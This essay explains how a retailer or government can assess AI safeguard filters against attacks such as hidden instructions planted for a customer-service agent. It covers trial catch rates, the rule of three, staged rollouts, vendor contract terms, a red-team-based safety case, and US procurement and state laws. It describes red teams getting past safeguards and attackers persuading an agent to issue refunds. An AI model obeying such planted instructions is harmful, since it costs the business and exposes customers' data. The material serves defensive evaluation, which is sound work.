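The average also obscures the filter's weakness against attacks that use hidden instructions, which made up 18 of the 24 it missed. The filter caught only 82% of these attacks, below the retailer's own standard. The retailer could ask the seller for a better version or stop the agent from opening attachments.

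To decide whether the filter is worthwhile, the retailer also needs to know how often real attacks happen, which it can't learn from the trial. Suppose it estimates from its records that there are 20 attempts a month, in the same mix as the test. About six would succeed without the filter and fewer than one with it, so the filter would prevent about five a month and mistakenly block 200 conversations. If each mistaken block takes five minutes of staff time, staff would spend about 17 hours a month on them. The filter is worth having if a successful attack does more harm than the loss of about three hours of staff time, before counting the price of the filter or the annoyance to customers.

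### What a perfect score would mean

Even if the filter had caught all 300 attacks, the retailer couldn't conclude that it misses nothing. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use the same calculation for side effects and call it the rule of three. If the filter catches all 300 test cases, m is about 1%, so the retailer could be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 1% of such attacks. Each miss in the test would raise that limit.

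| Attacks missed out of 300 | Miss rate in the trial | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 24 | 8.0% | 11% |

The rule applies only to attacks of the kind tested. A perfect score on 100 hidden instructions would put the limit for that kind of attack at 3%, but that limit would not apply to attempts to guess a customer's password. The cases also have to be independent. If 300 cases are really 30 attacks reworded ten times each, the limit could be closer to 10% than to 1%.

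To show that a safeguard's miss rate is below 0.1%, a buyer needs to test it on about 3,000 different attacks without a miss. Few mid-sized companies could afford that many tests, and published results give little reason to expect a miss rate that low. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

### A staged rollout

After the trial, the retailer can introduce the filter in stages. For the first two weeks, the filter only records what it would have blocked. The retailer then randomly divides customers into two groups and turns the filter on for one.

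The formula used to compare the bookkeeper's login checks also gives the time this comparison would take. Suppose 2% of conversations normally reach a member of staff, and mistaken blocks raise this to 2.5%. Suppose also that, without the filter, one conversation in a million would lead to a serious leak of customer data, and that the filter prevents 89% of these leaks.

| Effect to detect | Without the filter | With the filter | Conversations needed per group | Time |
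|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conversations passed to staff | 2.0% | 2.5% | 13,800 | 3 weeks |
| Fewer successful attacks of all kinds | 15 per 100,000 | 1.7 per 100,000 | 74,000 | 4 months |
| Fewer serious leaks | 1 per million | 0.11 per million | 11 million | 46 years |

The retailer can measure friction within a month. It can measure the filter's effect on common attacks within several months if it notices every successful attack, but half its customers have no filter during that time. It will never measure the effect on serious leaks this way. A manager who reviews the rollout after a month will therefore have solid figures for friction and almost none for protection, unless somebody includes the results of the 300 staged attacks.

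### Contract terms

Before signing, a buyer can ask for contract terms that require the seller to keep providing evidence after the sale. Sellers learn about attacks that get past their filters from their own tests and from other customers, and a contract can require them to report these attacks to the buyer in confidence within a week. This requirement could tempt a seller to test less thoroughly, so the buyer should also ask how many attacks the seller tried.

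The trial's results apply only to the version tested, so the retailer needs notice of any change to the filter or the model behind it, and access to the old version while it tests the new one. Rerunning the cases takes little time once they are automated. But if the filter runs on the seller's servers, the seller can record the cases and train the filter on them, so each retest should include some new cases.

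The right to publish test results lets several buyers share the cost of testing and gives the seller a reason to care about more than one customer's opinion. Sellers have resisted this before, as the makers of McAfee antivirus software did until a court stopped them. As a compromise, the buyer could give the seller 90 days to fix a weakness before describing it in public.

A seller's promise to compensate the buyer for successful attacks has the same problems as a security warranty, because serious attacks are rare and the seller can blame the customer. A promise to pay for failed retests avoids both problems. Suppose the retailer runs 100 new attacks each quarter and the seller refunds a month's fee whenever the filter catches fewer than 85. A filter that catches 92% of such attacks on average would fail about one retest in 170 by chance, while a filter that catches 75% would fail about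 99 in 100. The promise is therefore good evidence that the filter works, but only against the kinds of attack in the retest.

The retailer may not get all of these terms. It should insist first on notice and retesting, because both require little from the seller, and without them the trial's results may no longer apply after the next update.

### Safety cases

A large company or a government can ask for a safety case. *Defence Standard 00-56*, a UK Ministry of Defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an AI assistant that might help a novice cause large-scale harm. In it, a hypothetical developer has to show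 that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of risk.

The evidence starts with a set of harmful requests that experts choose to represent the steps towards an attack. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain useful answers. It records how long this takes and adds time for the accounts it would have banned. This time is more informative than the percentage of attempts blocked, because an attacker can keep trying. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may only delay someone who is willing to make a thousand.

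The next step is to estimate how many attackers the delay would defeat. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and could get two an hour from an assistant with no safeguards, which would take 100 hours. If getting past the safeguards takes another hour per answer, the same progress takes 300 hours, and anyone who gives up after 200 never gets there. In simplified form, the calculation is

added risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance of success without it)

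Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 people attempt an attack each year. Each has a 1% chance of success with no assistant, 5% with an unprotected one and 1.5% with a protected one. The unprotected assistant would add 0.4 successful attacks a year and the protected one 0.05, so the safeguards would prevent 0.35 a year. This figure estimates how much the safeguards protect, which a seal or a catch rate does not.

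The red team keeps looking for weaknesses after the assistant's release. If the developer forecasts that the risk will pass the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a method of defeating all the safeguards appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and acknowledge it would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, since it relies on expert judgement for the number of attackers and their patience.

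None of the claims in this safety case sets a limit on the false-alarm rate, so a buyer should request that rate too. A buyer can also check parts of the argument without trusting the final number, by asking whether the red team earned more for succeeding, whether its members owned shares in the developer, and whether the developer had trained its safeguards on their attempts.

A retailer has little selfish reason to pay for such a document, because safeguards against misuse mainly protect people outside the company. A government is responsible for those people, so it has more reason to ask for one.

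### What the US government asks for

American purchasing rules from 2025 and 2026 require much less than a safety case. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies to request four things when they buy a language model: an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. An agency that wants more can request the results of bias tests or ask which outputs the safety filters restrict. The memorandum doesn't tell agencies to request catch rates or false-alarm rates, although they may use sellers' broader disclosures to compare offers. Agencies often buy through resellers, and may then get only what the developer is willing to share.

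*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many US agencies, went much further. The clause would have let the government test the system its staff were using, at any time, with its own undisclosed benchmarks. Sellers would have had seven days to report a change that weakened the system's safety guardrails, and would have had to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days of access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. The government could also have suspended use until the seller fixed a problem. Secret tests on the live system would have prevented sellers from choosing the test cases, studying them in advance or submitting a special version for testing.

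The same draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the seller's discretionary policies. An agency may reasonably object to a seller deciding which lawful work the agency can do. But the draft did not distinguish needless refusals from useful ones. It listed safety among the things the government might test but set no minimum catch rate. Its ban on one kind of friction was therefore more definite than any of its requirements for protection.

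After sellers objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version exempts language models built into common products such as word processors, protects trade secrets, and gives sellers written notice and time to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents sellers, still warned that the clause could discourage contractors from using AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

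The clause was still a proposal when comments closed in August. Sellers won concessions even from the US government, so a mid-sized company shouldn't expect to get such terms just by asking.

### What three state laws will make public

Buyers of any size can read what state laws require developers to publish. The table compares the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the publication rules of SB 53, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

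| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Published | Published | Published |
| Results of risk assessments for new models | Summary published | Summary published | Summary published |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, with a summary and redacted report published |
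| Catch rates or false-alarm rates | Not required | Not required | Not required |

These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and they concern catastrophes, which New York and Illinois define as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The retailer's undeserved refunds are far too small to count, and the laws don't cover a small company that sells filters.

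None of the three laws requires developers to measure how well their safeguards work, even against catastrophes. A developer must explain how it uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work, and summarise its risk assessments. It could do this by publishing a miss rate or by writing that experts found the safeguards adequate. Developers in New York and Illinois must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are confidential. The public will get only anonymised totals, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so buyers can't use them to choose between developers.

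Illinois's audit requirement is the most promising part of the three state laws. The other two laws have no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and New York dropped one from an earlier draft (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check each developer against the developer's own standards. A developer that sets a low standard and meets it can therefore pass. Auditors must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer also has some discretion over what to redact.

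The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there changed the arrangement.

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a buyer has more reason to believe a published framework than an advertisement. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. New York's law also gives buyers no right to sue.

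### Objections

Publishing weaknesses can help attackers, but the danger depends on what a developer publishes. An attacker can use a filter's catch rate on hidden instructions to choose which product to try first, but not to work out how to get past it. A working attack is far more useful, so the seller should have time to fix the weakness before anyone publishes the attack. Secrecy also protects sellers whose filters are weak for reasons that attackers already know, so a buyer should ask for the rates even if it agrees to keep the methods confidential.

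Test results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, because sellers replace their models and attackers change their methods. A contract can require retesting when the model changes, but keeping up with attackers requires someone to keep paying for tests that use new attacks. A buyer that can't afford those tests should treat an old catch rate as the best case for current performance.

Demands for evidence may also shut out small sellers. A yearly outside test that costs $30,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a seller with $300,000, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one with $300 million. To ease the burden on small sellers, several buyers could accept the same test, or the buyer could pay for it. A buyer-run trial may even help a small seller, because it lets a company with no reputation show that its filter works. Without a trial, a cautious buyer is more likely to choose a well-known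 company.

Finally, buyers can reduce any demand to a checklist. A US agency can collect all four items that Vought requires without learning whether any of the safeguards work. Asking for a measured result is better than asking for a document, but a seller can tune its product to score well. Testing on cases the seller hasn't seen makes this harder, and so does measuring false alarms on the same version and setting that produced the score.

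### What no buyer can get

No buyer, however large, can get proof that a safeguard will prevent a harm that has never happened. The rule of three works because the tester can write 300 attacks of a known kind, but nobody can sample attacks that nobody has thought of. Safety cases have the same gap. The argument that Clymer and colleagues describe depends on experts agreeing that they have found the only route by which the assistant could raise the risk above the limit. If they have missed another route, the red team will have tested the wrong requests.

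A buyer can, however, limit the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw. Suppose the retailer's payment system, which the agent can't change, rejects any refund from the agent above $50 and allows at most 20 a day. The agent then can't lose more than $1,000 a day in refunds, whatever an attacker persuades it to do. An engineer can check such a limit in an hour, without estimating how often attacks happen or how many the filter misses. The limit doesn't prevent a leak of customers' addresses, and a customer who is owed $80 has to wait for an employee.
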